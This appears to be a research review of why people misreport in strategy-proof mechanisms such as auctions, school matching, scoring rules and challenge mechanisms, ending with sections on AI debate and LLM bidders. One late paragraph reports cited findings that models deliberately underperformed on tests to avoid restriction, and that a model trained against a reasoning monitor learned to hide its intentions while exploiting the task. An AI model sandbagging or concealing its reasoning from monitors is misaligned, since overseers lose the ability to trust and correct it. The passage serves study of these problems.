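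Practice may help so little because bidding too high rarely changes the result. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the object at $60 but bids $66. Her four rivals bid their own values honestly, and each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In 81 per cent of auctions a rival outbids her. In another 13 per cent she wins at a price below $60, as she would have with an honest bid. In the remaining 6 per cent she wins only because she overbid, and pays about $3 more than the object is worth to her. Overbidding therefore loses her an average of 19 cents an auction. Kagel and colleagues suggested that people bid high because it seems to improve their chance of winning at no cost, and bidders rarely suffer a loss that would correct that impression.

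The incentive to be honest is therefore weak, as it is under the quadratic scoring rule. A misreport never helps the person who makes it, but the harm to them may be too small or too rare for anyone to notice.

### Harmless misreports

Critics of the matching evidence similarly argue that applicants with no chance of a scholarship lose nothing by leaving it off their list, so omitting it may be a sensible way to save trouble.

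In *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, Artemov, Che and He (2017) examined university admissions in the Australian state of Victoria, where applicants could list the same course at full price or with a government subsidy that covered more than half the fee. Of 2,915 applicants who had room left on their lists and listed a full-price course that was also available with the subsidy, 1,009 (35 per cent) left out the cheaper version. Adding it would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of them (1.4 to 19.9 per cent). The range is wide because nobody knows where these applicants would have ranked the cheaper course. Applicants could revise their lists, and over time the number of omissions rose while the number that affected the result fell.

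*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) shows theoretically that in a large market, almost every applicant could submit an untruthful list and the final assignment could still be close to the one honesty would produce. *Leveraging Uncertainty* (2024), a survey of field studies from several countries, likewise describes most such mistakes as having no effect on the outcome.

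This helps a university that only wants to fill its places sensibly, but not anyone who wants to learn what applicants prefer. Artemov and colleagues show by simulation that researchers who treat the lists as true preferences underestimate how much applicants like popular and small colleges, because many people who would like to attend these colleges leave them off their lists.

Not all the misreports are harmless. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cite Hungarian data in which 12 to 19 per cent of the detectable misreports were costly, at $3,000 or more each. They also show that the errors in Li's experiment don't fit the pattern expected if people were careless only when mistakes cost them little. The least costly error for a participant with a high priority score is to swap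 the two least valuable prizes, but almost nobody did this. The most costly error for a participant with a low score is to rank the least valuable prize first, and participants with the two lowest scores did this about a fifth of the time.

### Loss aversion

Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that some of these people misreported deliberately because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If an applicant's list shapes what she hopes for, she may leave out an unlikely prize to avoid the disappointment of not getting it.

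Meisner and von Wangenheim develop a version of this theory that a simple case can illustrate. An applicant is certain of a place at South. With probability p, North is also attainable, and it is worth D more to her. Ranking North first raises the expected value of her place by pD, but it also gives her something to hope for. If she gets North, she enjoys a gain of D compared with South, which she had expected with probability 1 − p. If she gets South, she feels a loss of D compared with North, which she had expected with probability p. Let losses count λ times as much as gains, and let these feelings matter as much as the place itself. On average they come to

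p(1 − p)D − λp(1 − p)D = −(λ − 1)p(1 − p)D.

Ranking North first is worthwhile only if pD is larger than this penalty, which requires (λ − 1)(1 − p) < 1. If losses count three times as much as gains, she should rank North first only when her chance of getting in is above one half. If they count at most twice as much, she should always rank truthfully.

The theory explains why people with poor prospects misreport most, and why they do so even when it costs them money. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this, because no other list gives a better chance of reaching any given level of satisfaction than a truthful one. But the theory works only if people are strongly loss averse. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a review of more than 600 estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ, in which the average was about 2 and only 38 per cent of estimates were higher. In the version by Dreyfuss and colleagues,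 which treats each school as a different kind of life, milder loss aversion can lead people to rank schools in the wrong order, but no one leaves a school out unless λ exceeds 3.

Dreyfuss and colleagues estimate λ at 2.0 in Li's experiment, with large differences between people, and their model fits the data far better than one without loss aversion. Meisner and von Wangenheim find that 71.0 per cent of the lists were truthful and 87.5 per cent were either truthful or possibly the best choice for a loss-averse person. Their theory can therefore explain at most 57 per cent of the misreports, well above the 30 per cent it could explain if people picked untruthful lists at random. No degree of loss aversion would justify the other 43 per cent.

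More direct evidence is less favourable to the theory. When Li repeated the experiment as a single round with prizes 12 times as large, 12 of the 13 participants with the lowest priority score were truthful, although the theory predicts that they should misreport most. The sample is tiny, but the result is the opposite of the ten-round version's. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of their medical students where they expected to match, and reminded them of the answer as they made their lists. This did not change how many misreported, though a reminder may be too weak to change what people hope for.

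After the match, the Israeli applicants who had ranked funding too low or left it out mostly said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their chances of admission. If their chances were slim, leaving funding out could have been harmless, or they may have wanted to avoid a likely disappointment. Those who wanted to improve their chances of admission misunderstood how deferred acceptance works, since giving up a scholarship did not improve anyone's chance of a place.

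## Is misreporting caused by misunderstanding, low effort or other motives?

The medical students and Israeli applicants who misreported could have done so for several reasons, each calling for a different remedy. A clearer procedure should help people who misunderstand the rules, and larger payments should help people who don't make the effort to work out their best report. Neither will do much for people who want something other than the payment. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart by counting misreports, so they have run experiments that try to change one possible cause at a time.

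### Mistaking one game for another

In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott published an experiment in which people could either sell a card or keep it and be paid $2 by the experimenters. Each person named the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenters then drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the card for the amount of the offer. Otherwise she kept the card and collected the $2. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method applied to a sale, and the best price to name is $2. Someone who asks for $3 and draws an offer of $2.50 ends up with $2 instead of $2.50.

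Many people asked for more than $2 for a card that was worth exactly $2 to everyone, so unusual tastes cannot explain their answers. Cason and Plott concluded that these people had mistaken the procedure for an ordinary sale, in which sellers receive the price they name and so have good reason to name a high one. People who make this mistake are neither careless nor dishonest, because they are responding sensibly to the rules they think apply.

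Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, used the same card task in the first of three online experiments, which had more than 3,800 participants in total. People named prices closer to the card's true value when the card was worth more, and further from it when the range of possible offers was wider. It made no difference whether they were certain to receive their earnings, had only a chance of receiving them or were answering hypothetically. If people misreported because accuracy wasn't worth the effort, real money should have made their prices more accurate. Drichoutis and colleagues also doubt that misunderstanding explains their results, because they took strict measures to ensure that participants followed the instructions. But someone can understand the instructions and still set a price out of habit, as they would in an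 ordinary sale.

### Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms

People who lose track of the rules might do better under a procedure that leaves less to work out. In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises, bidders drop out, and the last one left wins at the current price. Choosing when to drop out has the same consequences as choosing a bid in a sealed-bid second-price auction. William Vickrey, who analysed both formats in 1961, used the ascending auction to explain why honesty is best in the sealed one. But Li points out that, in practice, bidders stay closer to their true values in the ascending auction.

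Li (2017) formalized this difference in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a participant could depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder and the price in an ascending auction has reached $6. If she quits now, she gets nothing, and if she stays and plans to quit at $10, she can do no worse. Once the price passes $10, she can at best avoid a loss by staying, so she should quit.

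Now suppose she is choosing between sealed bids of $10 and $11. The best result of bidding $11 is winning at a low price, say $3, and the worst result of bidding $10 is losing. The sealed auction therefore fails the test, although $11 is never the better bid. To see that $11 is never better, she has to go through the cases and notice that whenever $11 wins at $3, $10 would have won at $3 too. Economists call this contingent reasoning. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone incapable of contingent reasoning could still recognise it as best.

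Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. In the first five rounds of the second-price auction, the second-highest bid, which sets the price, differed by an average of $8.04 from its value under truthful bidding. In the ascending auction, it differed by $3.19. In the next five rounds, the errors fell to $4.99 in the second-price auction and $1.77 in the ascending auction. For comparison, the winner could expect a profit of about $4 if everyone bid truthfully.

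The students also divided four cash prizes. When they submitted ranked lists, as in the version described earlier, 36 per cent of games ended with a different allocation from the one that truthful lists would have produced. When they took turns picking from the prizes that were left, only 7 per cent of games did.

The form of a mechanism clearly matters, but this comparison doesn't prove that misunderstanding is the only cause of misreporting. A student who picks from the remaining prizes needs no contingent reasoning, and she also knows what she can get. Taking turns therefore both simplifies the task and removes a loss-averse person's reason to misreport, which is to avoid disappointment.

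Later tests have been less favourable. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024), pairs of participants divided 20 units of a good, and each participant had a preferred amount. In the direct version, both stated an amount and a strategy-proof formula set the division. Pairs reached the intended division about half the time. In an obviously strategy-proof version, both started with 10 units and moved one unit at a time until somebody stopped, and the results were no better. Participants were more likely to choose correctly at any single step than in the other versions, but they had to do so several times in a row. Someone who chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time would get through five steps without a mistake only 77 per cent of the time. The experimenters ran the direct version in 2017 and the obviously strategy-proof one in 2021, which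 weakens the comparison.

A third version worked much better. Participants could see their partner's tentative report and the outcome of each report they could make themselves, and they could keep revising their own report until time ran out. This also removes the need for contingent reasoning, because people can see the consequences instead of imagining them.

*Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) varied both the trading rule and the way participants made their choices. Five people each own one of five objects arranged in a line, like work shifts ordered by time of day. Each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Under top trading cycles, everyone points to the owner of the object they want most, and people who form a closed loop trade and leave. Under the Crawler, neighbours swap when each prefers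 the other's object, and people leave once they hold the best object still available to them. Participants either submitted a full ranking or made their choices in stages. Only the staged Crawler, in which people decide whether to stop or move one place along the line, is obviously strategy-proof.

| Version | First choice truthful | Truthful throughout | Welfare, compared with full honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
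| Crawler, in stages | 94% | 63% | 93% |
| Crawler, full ranking | 55% | 49% | 81% |
| Top trading cycles, in stages | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Top trading cycles, full ranking | 69% | 66% | 86% |

The staged Crawler produced by far the most truthful first choices, but complete honesty was no more common than in the best of the other versions. The comparison of complete honesty is somewhat unfair to the Crawler, because staged choices give people more chances to misreport and the experimenters accepted only rankings in which preference declined on either side of a favourite. Top trading cycles did worse in stages than with a full ranking, so breaking a mechanism into steps is not enough by itself. Steps seem to help people when each one is safe whatever happens next.

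### Explaining why truth is best

A better description changes what people understand without changing the mechanism, so it is a cleaner test of misunderstanding. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) turns the earlier argument about attainable programmes into a two-step description. First, everyone else's reports determine the menu of places an applicant could get. Then the applicant receives the place on that menu that she ranked highest.

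In a laboratory experiment with 542 participants, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of explaining deferred acceptance. The traditional description goes through the rounds of applications and rejections. Many participants who received it learned to calculate the outcome, but this hardly helped them see that honesty was best. The group given this description scored 56 per cent on questions about strategy-proofness, compared with 54 per cent for people who had received no explanation. Those given a menu description scored 71 per cent.

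Behaviour changed less, with truthful rankings rising from 48 to 59 per cent. The improvement may have been small because few people understood the idea well enough to rely on it. Participants who scored above 75 per cent on the questions ranked truthfully 83 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who scored lower. This 37-point gap probably overstates what teaching can achieve, since people who score well may also be more careful or more able. The 11-point rise is a safer estimate of the benefit of a better explanation, though the explanation tested still left many people confused.

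Some of that 46 per cent probably reflects the habit of ranking things in their true order, which Guillen and Veszteg revealed with their reversed mechanism.

Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025), in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, tried a similar two-step description for top trading cycles. It increased truthful reporting, but less so among participants who struggle with numbers, who may need the explanation most.

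Telling people that a mechanism is strategy-proof, without explaining why, can also work. Guillén and Hakimov asked first-year economics students which of three essay topics they would most like, then used top trading cycles to spread the students evenly across the topics. Most wanted the same topic, so many were bound to be disappointed. The assurance significantly increased truthful reporting. But similar assurances did not stop many Israeli applicants from misreporting.

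### Do larger stakes reduce errors?

If people reason badly because they don't try, paying them more should help. Low effort is a plausible explanation because most misreports cost people little. In 1989, Glenn Harrison argued that participants in auction experiments lost so little money by bidding far from the theoretical optimum that researchers could learn little about them from their bids.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people tend to get wrong. One required contingent thinking, the skill that sealed-bid auctions demand. Some students received nothing for correct answers, some received standard laboratory payments, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. With the highest payments, students took 40 per cent longer to answer, so they were probably trying harder.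 But their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and were still far from free of bias on every task. The largest gains were on problems where people could avoid a mistake by not trusting their first intuition.

Higher stakes did not clearly make Li's students more accurate either. In the single-round experiment with prizes 12 times as large, 40 per cent of games with ranked lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 44 per cent in the first low-stakes round. With turn-taking, the figures were 8 per cent at high stakes and 17 per cent at low stakes. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is not exact, because the low-stakes groups had played 20 rounds of auctions first, which may have helped or tired them. Still, switching from ranked lists to turn-taking reduced wrong allocations far more than raising the prizes did.

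Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, reviews evidence that small payments can weaken people's existing motivation and that very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. He also warns that complicated payment schemes can produce worse answers than simple unpaid questions.

### Paying people to find things out

These experiments gave participants all the information they needed. Outside the laboratory, a reporter often has to gather it, and the payment rule may make gathering it a waste of time.

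The earlier forecaster starts at 50 per cent and could spend an afternoon learning whether the real chance is 30 or 70 per cent. Under the binarized scoring rule with a $100 prize, honest reports give her a 75 per cent chance of winning if she stays ignorant and 79 per cent if she does the work. The work adds $4 to her expected winnings, so she won't do it if she values the afternoon at $10. The experimenter could make the work worthwhile by raising the prize above $250, but most of the extra money would reward her for an answer she can give without working.

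The experimenter could instead ask only whether the event is more likely to happen than not, and pay her $100 if she picks the right side. This rule is still proper, because she does best by naming the side she thinks is more likely. She can expect $50 if she stays ignorant and $70 if she works. The work is now worth $20 to her, and the experimenter pays less overall.

No proper rule that pays between $0 and $100 can make this work worth more than $20. An uninformed forecaster could choose at random between the two reports that an informed one might make. She would be on the right side half the time, while the informed forecaster is on the right side 70 per cent of the time. Being on the right side pays at most $100 more than being on the wrong side, so the 20-point advantage is worth at most $20 on average.

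The side-picking rule elicits less detail. A forecaster who answers "more likely" earns the same whether she believes 70 or 90 per cent, so the rule is not strictly proper. A designer who wants both effort and precision can choose at random between this rule and the quadratic one. The table includes a version that applies the side-picking rule with 90 per cent probability. The last column gives the expected loss for someone who believes 70 per cent but reports 80.

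| Rule | Expected pay without work | Expected pay with work | Value of the work | Loss from a misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $75.00 | $79.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Right side of 50% | $50.00 | $70.00 | $20.00 | nothing |
| Mixture | $52.50 | $70.90 | $18.40 | $0.10 |

The designer also needs to know roughly what the forecaster believes at the start. Suppose she begins at 90 per cent and could learn that the real chance is 80 or 100. She will answer "more likely than not" in either case, so the side-picking rule gives her no reason to work, while under the quadratic rule the work raises her expected payment by $1. A better rule asks whether the chance is above or below 90 per cent. "Above" could pay $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and "below" $88.89 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. The work then raises her expected payment by $5.56.

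The threshold questions that Danz and colleagues recommended therefore have another advantage, because they reward people for checking which side of the threshold they should be on.

### Dislike of lying

Some people tell the truth without any incentive, and the wording of the question affects how many do. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, had 159 participants at Texas A&M University play workers and employers. In each round, two workers privately learned whether they were beginners or experts and then sent reports that determined their tasks and pay. A beginner earned the same whichever report she sent. Claiming to be an expert cost the employer $2 and usually earned her colleague $2 more, so workers as a group had a reason to lie.

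When workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B", beginners sent the truthful report 20 per cent of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they told the truth 65 per cent of the time. The payoffs were identical, so only the wording can explain the difference.

Another version kept the neutral labels but added a third option, so the truthful report became the only one that could never leave a worker worse off. Beginners reported truthfully 27 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Workers rarely chose the third option, and a false report cost a beginner only about five cents on average, so this result doesn't show that people ignore incentives.

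The experiment also cannot show how much money people would give up to be honest, because beginners gained nothing personally by lying. Brown and colleagues cite better evidence from a review by Johannes Abeler and others of 90 papers, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. They give up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

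This may help to explain the Pittsburgh result. A beginner who types "I am an expert" is plainly lying, but moving a slider from 80 to 70 per cent while the chances of winning shown beneath it change may feel more like choosing a bet. If so, displaying the incentives could weaken people's dislike of lying as well as confuse them, but this is conjecture.

### Distrust

Bidding honestly in a second-price auction is safe only if the auctioneer follows the rules. Suppose a bidder values the item at $40 and bids that, and the next highest bid is $25. A dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid of $39 and charge her $39 instead of $25. If she suspects this, she has good reason to bid less. An auctioneer could also invent rivals in an ascending auction, but staying in until the price reaches $40 would still never leave her worse off than quitting early. Li proves more generally that obviously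 strategy-proof mechanisms can carry out exactly the rules that an organiser can carry out when participants can hold her only to promises whose breach they could detect themselves.

Distrust can also outlast the experiment that caused it. In a study Gneezy describes, Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Significantly fewer of them came back for a second study, and many of those who did behaved differently. But people also misreport when they trust the organisers, as the American medical students did. Bad advice can also mislead people who trust it, as the matching programme's early assurance could have done.

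### Which causes have the strongest evidence?

Misunderstanding is the best-supported explanation. People report more truthfully when they can see the consequences of their choices or when someone explains why honesty is best, even though the incentives stay the same. But the 11-point gain from the menu description is modest, and the larger improvements came from procedures that removed the need for contingent reasoning. Those procedures may also have removed other reasons to misreport.

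There is also strong evidence that people dislike lying, but this dislike mainly explains why they are honest when they could gain by lying, and explains less about why they misreport when honesty is in their interest. Distrust and loss aversion probably matter for some people, but there is less evidence that either causes much of the misreporting in strategy-proof mechanisms.

Low effort doesn't explain errors well in tasks that supply all the information, since people who try harder mostly make the same mistakes. It explains uninformed reports much better, because a proper scoring rule may reward people too little for gathering information.

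## Does letting one party challenge another's report produce honesty?

The participants in the auctions and belief experiments reported things that nobody else could contradict. Sometimes, though, a second person also knows the truth. For example, a manufacturer and a customer may both see that a custom-made part is excellent, even though a court could not tell. A mechanism can then pay one of them to expose the other's lies. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that in most economic settings, such mechanisms need at most three stages to carry out almost any rule the parties might choose.

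### The test offer

Oliver Hart and John Moore gave a simple example in 2003. A seller will deliver an object that turns out to be worth either $70 or $20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller want to share the value equally, so the price should be $35 or $10. Both will later know the value, but a court will not. The contract therefore cannot make the price depend on the value, though it can make the price depend on what the buyer announces.

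1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. The seller lets the announcement stand or challenges it. If he lets it stand, they trade at $35 after "high" or $10 after "low".
3. If he challenges, the buyer pays a $25 fine and receives a new offer, at $75 after "high" or $25 after "low". If she accepts, the seller gets the price and her fine. If she refuses, he pays a $25 fine too, and nobody gets the object.

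The new offer tests whether a buyer who said "low" was honest. An honest buyer will not pay $25 for an object worth $20, but one who lied will accept because the object is worth $70.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain if worth $70 | Buyer's gain if worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | $35 | $35 | −$15 |
| "High", challenge, buyer accepts | $100 | −$30 | −$80 |
| "High", challenge, buyer refuses | −$25 | −$25 | −$25 |
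| "Low", no challenge | $10 | $60 | $10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | $50 | $20 | −$30 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −$25 | −$25 | −$25 |

We can find each side's best choice by working backward from the last decision. Suppose the object is worth $70, the buyer has said "low" and the seller has challenged her. She ends up with $20 if she accepts the offer and loses $25 if she refuses, so she accepts. The seller can foresee this, so he challenges the lie and makes $50 instead of $10. The buyer can foresee the challenge, so she says "high", which leaves her with $35 instead of the $20 she would get by lying. The seller doesn't challenge "high", because she would refuse to pay $75 and he would lose $25. If the object is worth $20, the buyer does best to say "low", and a challenge would again fail.

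Economists call this backward induction. It shows that honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of plans in which each party's choice is best for that party at every point in the game, including points that play should never reach.

That is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness, because the buyer's best report depends on what she expects the seller to do. Let s be the chance that he challenges a lie and t the chance that he challenges an honest "high". When the object is worth $70, lying brings her 60 − 40s on average and honesty brings 35 − 60t. Honesty therefore pays only if

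s > 0.625 + 1.5t.

Even if the reporter is sure that the challenger won't challenge an honest report, she does better to be honest only if she expects him to challenge more than 62.5 per cent of lies. If she thinks he would challenge an honest report more than a quarter of the time, she does better to lie, even if he would challenge every lie.

### The Melbourne experiment

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018). The researchers used the numbers above as points, each worth 10 Australian cents. Half the students were buyers and half sellers. The instructions listed the payoffs for every combination of choices, and everyone answered practice questions first. Each student played ten rounds in which both sides knew the value and ten in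 which they were slightly unsure of it.

When both sides knew the value was 70, buyers lied 30.8 per cent of the time. The later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of these lies and only 4.1 per cent of honest "high" announcements, and buyers caught lying accepted the test offer more than nine times in ten. At those rates, a buyer could expect about 33 points from honesty and at most 23 from lying. Buyers lied less with practice, but they still lied about 24 per cent of the time in the last four rounds.

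Students who chose so well at the later stages probably understood the rules. To find out what buyers were thinking, Aghion and colleagues ran 30 or 40 rounds with 90 new participants. They paid the buyers to state how likely they thought a challenge was, using a method related to BDM. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas above to the buyers' average answers and to what sellers actually did.

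| | Challenge to a lie | Challenge to an honest "high" | Expected points from lying | Expected points from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers believed | 58.7% | 30.4% | 36.5 | 16.8 |
| What sellers did | 85.0% | 9.1% | 26.0 | 29.5 |

Buyers doubted that sellers would act rationally. They thought sellers would often challenge an honest announcement, although a seller who did so would almost certainly lose money. Buyers' stated beliefs implied that lying would earn them more in 79.2 per cent of the cases in which they lied, but also in 72.7 per cent of the cases in which they told the truth. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying rather than from the incentives.

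These percentages may be too high. The accurate answers were close to 0 and 100 per cent, so careless answers would mostly err towards the middle, which would make lying look more profitable. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation may be sensitive to measurement error.

A further experiment, in which the seller could not challenge a "high" announcement, gives better evidence that buyers lie because they fear the seller. This change should make no difference if everyone is rational. But when both sides knew the value, the rate of lying fell by 15.6 percentage points, and it was only 7.1 per cent among students who played these rounds in the second half of their session. Caution may explain part of this effect, because removing the challenge removed a risk as well as the doubt about sellers. With the challenge in place, an honest buyer risked losing 25 points, while a liar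 was sure of at least 20, so some buyers may have lied even though they thought an unjustified challenge unlikely. Removing the challenge also has limited use as a remedy, because it fails in more complicated settings where both parties have something to report.

Buyers remained pessimistic as they gained experience, partly because many of them kept saying "low" and never found out how sellers would respond to an honest "high". In the longer experiment, 26.7 per cent of buyers lied in at least nine rounds out of ten, and they told 64.2 per cent of all the lies.

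### Slight uncertainty about the value

In the other ten rounds, the buyer and the seller each saw one ball drawn from a container of 20. Most of the balls were red if the object was worth 70 and blue if it was worth 20, but one or two were the wrong colour. Each side's information was therefore 95 or 90 per cent reliable, and neither could be certain what the other had seen.

This small change destroys the equilibrium in which everyone is honest. Suppose everyone expects honesty, and a buyer who has seen a blue ball says "low". If the seller challenges her, she infers that he saw a red ball. One red and one blue ball are equally likely to have come from either container, so she now values the object at 45 on average and accepts the offer at 25. But if buyers accept the offer after honestly saying "low", a seller who has seen a blue ball can also profit by challenging. More reliable information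 does not help, because the odds are still even after one ball of each colour, whether mistakes happen 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

| | Value known | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer saw red but said "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller saw red and challenged "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Seller saw blue but challenged "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyer saw blue, said "low" and accepted when challenged | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

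Buyers lied about as often when the error rate was 1 per cent as when it was 5 per cent. Sellers made fewer unjustified challenges at the lower error rate, 10.3 per cent compared with 20.8 per cent.

The argument about the two balls explains the unjustified challenges better than it explains the lies. In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most plausible for selfish players, buyers still announce what they saw. The theory predicts more lying only if some buyers will also give up money to punish a seller who challenges them. The share of buyers who thought sellers would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4 to 25.4 per cent, and more buyers feared that an honest report would be challenged.

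### Retaliation against justified challenges

Aghion and colleagues chose payoffs that made revenge expensive. A buyer caught lying who refused the test offer lost 45 points and cost the seller 75, so she paid the equivalent of 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost. Estimates from a related experiment suggested that people would pay only 17 to 46 cents to take a dollar from someone else in revenge.

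Revenge is much cheaper when a buyer can tell a small lie. Suppose an object is worth $200 to her, she says $190, and a challenge brings an offer at $195, with the same $25 fines. Refusing the offer costs her the $5 she would have gained. It costs the seller $245: the $195 price, the $25 fine he would have received from her, and the $25 fine he now pays himself. She gives up about two cents for each dollar he loses. Raising the fines should strengthen the incentives in theory, but it also increases the seller's loss from a refusal while the buyer still gives up only $5.

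Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke this kind of retaliation. In an earlier version of their work, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), sellers first chose how much costly effort to put into making a good valuable, and buyers then announced its value. Buyers usually understated it slightly, and sellers seldom challenged them. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused 80 per cent of the test offers, which left both sides paying fines with nothing traded. Pairs who could opt out of the mechanism usually did.

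Random mistakes don't explain the refusals well, because they would also have led buyers to accept offers that they should have refused. Buyers who had scored as more vengeful on a questionnaire about revenge two weeks earlier told significantly more small lies. They probably knew that they would refuse the test offer and expected sellers not to challenge them.

Changing the payoffs did not solve the problem. With a much smaller fine, buyers still refused 65 per cent of test offers after small lies, and only 34.5 per cent of announcements were truthful. Giving honest buyers a larger share of the gains reduced small lies, but refusals remained common. In both versions, only about a third of pairs kept the mechanism when they had the choice.

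Fehr and colleagues then designed a mechanism that takes resentment into account. According to the online appendix to the 2021 article, the original mechanism's main weakness was sellers' reluctance to challenge false announcements. Under the new rules, a seller feels wronged exactly when he should challenge, so his wish to retaliate overcomes his reluctance. This version achieved high rates of honesty and efficient trade.

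### Reporting at the same time

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) made a more basic change in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*. Their Simultaneous Report mechanism has two stages instead of three. Both parties report at the same time, so neither has to commit to a report and then wait for the other to challenge it.

Chen and colleagues' proof also assumes less about the participants. In the original mechanism, a seller must trust a buyer to choose sensibly at the next step, even after seeing her tell a lie that should lose her money. Chen and colleagues assume only initial rationalizability, meaning that people start by believing that everyone is rational but may conclude anything after a surprise. They also prove that slight uncertainty about the facts does not undermine their mechanism.

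In experiments, the mechanism produced high rates of honesty with and without such uncertainty. It did better than several earlier mechanisms on both honesty and efficiency, and participants were willing to use it when they had a choice. These results are more reassuring than the proof alone. The proof relies on initial rationalizability, which assumes that buyers start out believing the sellers are rational, but many of the Melbourne buyers doubted the sellers' rationality from the start.

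### How AI debate differs

AI debate also relies on an opponent to expose falsehoods. In both cases, honesty is the better strategy only if the opponent usually catches lies and honest statements usually withstand a challenge. The Melbourne results show that the second condition matters as much as the first. Many buyers who expected sellers to catch most lies still had reason to lie if they expected sellers to challenge truthful reports too.

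In the Moore-Repullo mechanism, the buyer's response to the test offer settles the seller's challenge, so nobody has to judge who is right. A seller who challenges an honest report normally loses money. In a debate, a judge decides, so a challenge to a true statement succeeds whenever it persuades the judge.

Debate should be less vulnerable to retaliation if it is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A debater then cannot accept a small loss to inflict a large one, which is what the buyers did when they refused test offers. A debater also has no reason to let a small lie pass for fear of a fine that both sides would pay.

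Another difference is that a human buyer acts on what she expects the seller to do, while reinforcement learning rewards a debater according to what its opponent and the judge actually do. Unfounded pessimism about the other side should therefore matter less in training. But a model that almost never argues honestly would get little feedback on how honest arguments fare, so it might keep lying, much like the buyers who never tried saying "high".

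## Do AI models report truthfully when the rules are explained to them?

A developer can give a language model an incentive to report truthfully in two ways. The first is to describe the reward rule in a prompt, in which case the model must work out its best report from the text, much as a participant in an experiment does from the instructions. The second is to use the rule to calculate the training reward, which changes the model's behaviour whether or not it ever reads the rule.

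When incentives are explained to a model, it can misread the rules just as a student can, so human misunderstandings of such rules are directly relevant. They are only indirectly relevant to rewards applied during training, though a model that misunderstands a rule may never try the honest report and so never earn the reward for it.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) similarly distinguishes strategic awareness from evolutionary pressure. Strategic awareness requires some understanding of the situation. For example, some models have deliberately done badly on a test after reading that a high score would lead developers to restrict them or remove the tested skill. Evolutionary pressure can operate without that understanding, because if developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the misbehaviour they miss survives. In one experiment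 the paper cites, training against a monitor that read a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions while it continued to exploit the task.

The prompts in the experiments below described incentives, but the models earned nothing. Each prompt told the model what the object or school was worth to it, and the auction prompts also told it to maximise its profit. A model's false report is easier to interpret than a person's, because tiredness and small stakes are unlikely explanations. But the experiments measure how well a model pursues a goal it has been given, not whether it honestly reports its own beliefs.

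### Bidding in second-price auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had copies of the same model bid against each other in groups of three. The table gives the average distance between a bid and the bidder's true value, as a percentage of the average value. In the first column, the bidders' values were unrelated. In the other two, the values shared a component, so a bidder with a high value tended to face rivals with high values. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in all three cases.

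| Bidder | Sealed bids, unrelated values | Sealed bids, related values | Ascending auction, related values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 1.4% | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 53.1% | too few bids |

The human figures are rough because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics in older publications. The ascending-auction figures for Claude and Gemini rest on only 46 bids each, and Gemini's comes from a version in which bidders could not see their rivals drop out. GPT-5-mini has no figure because its responses gave the best strategy without going through the auction price by price.

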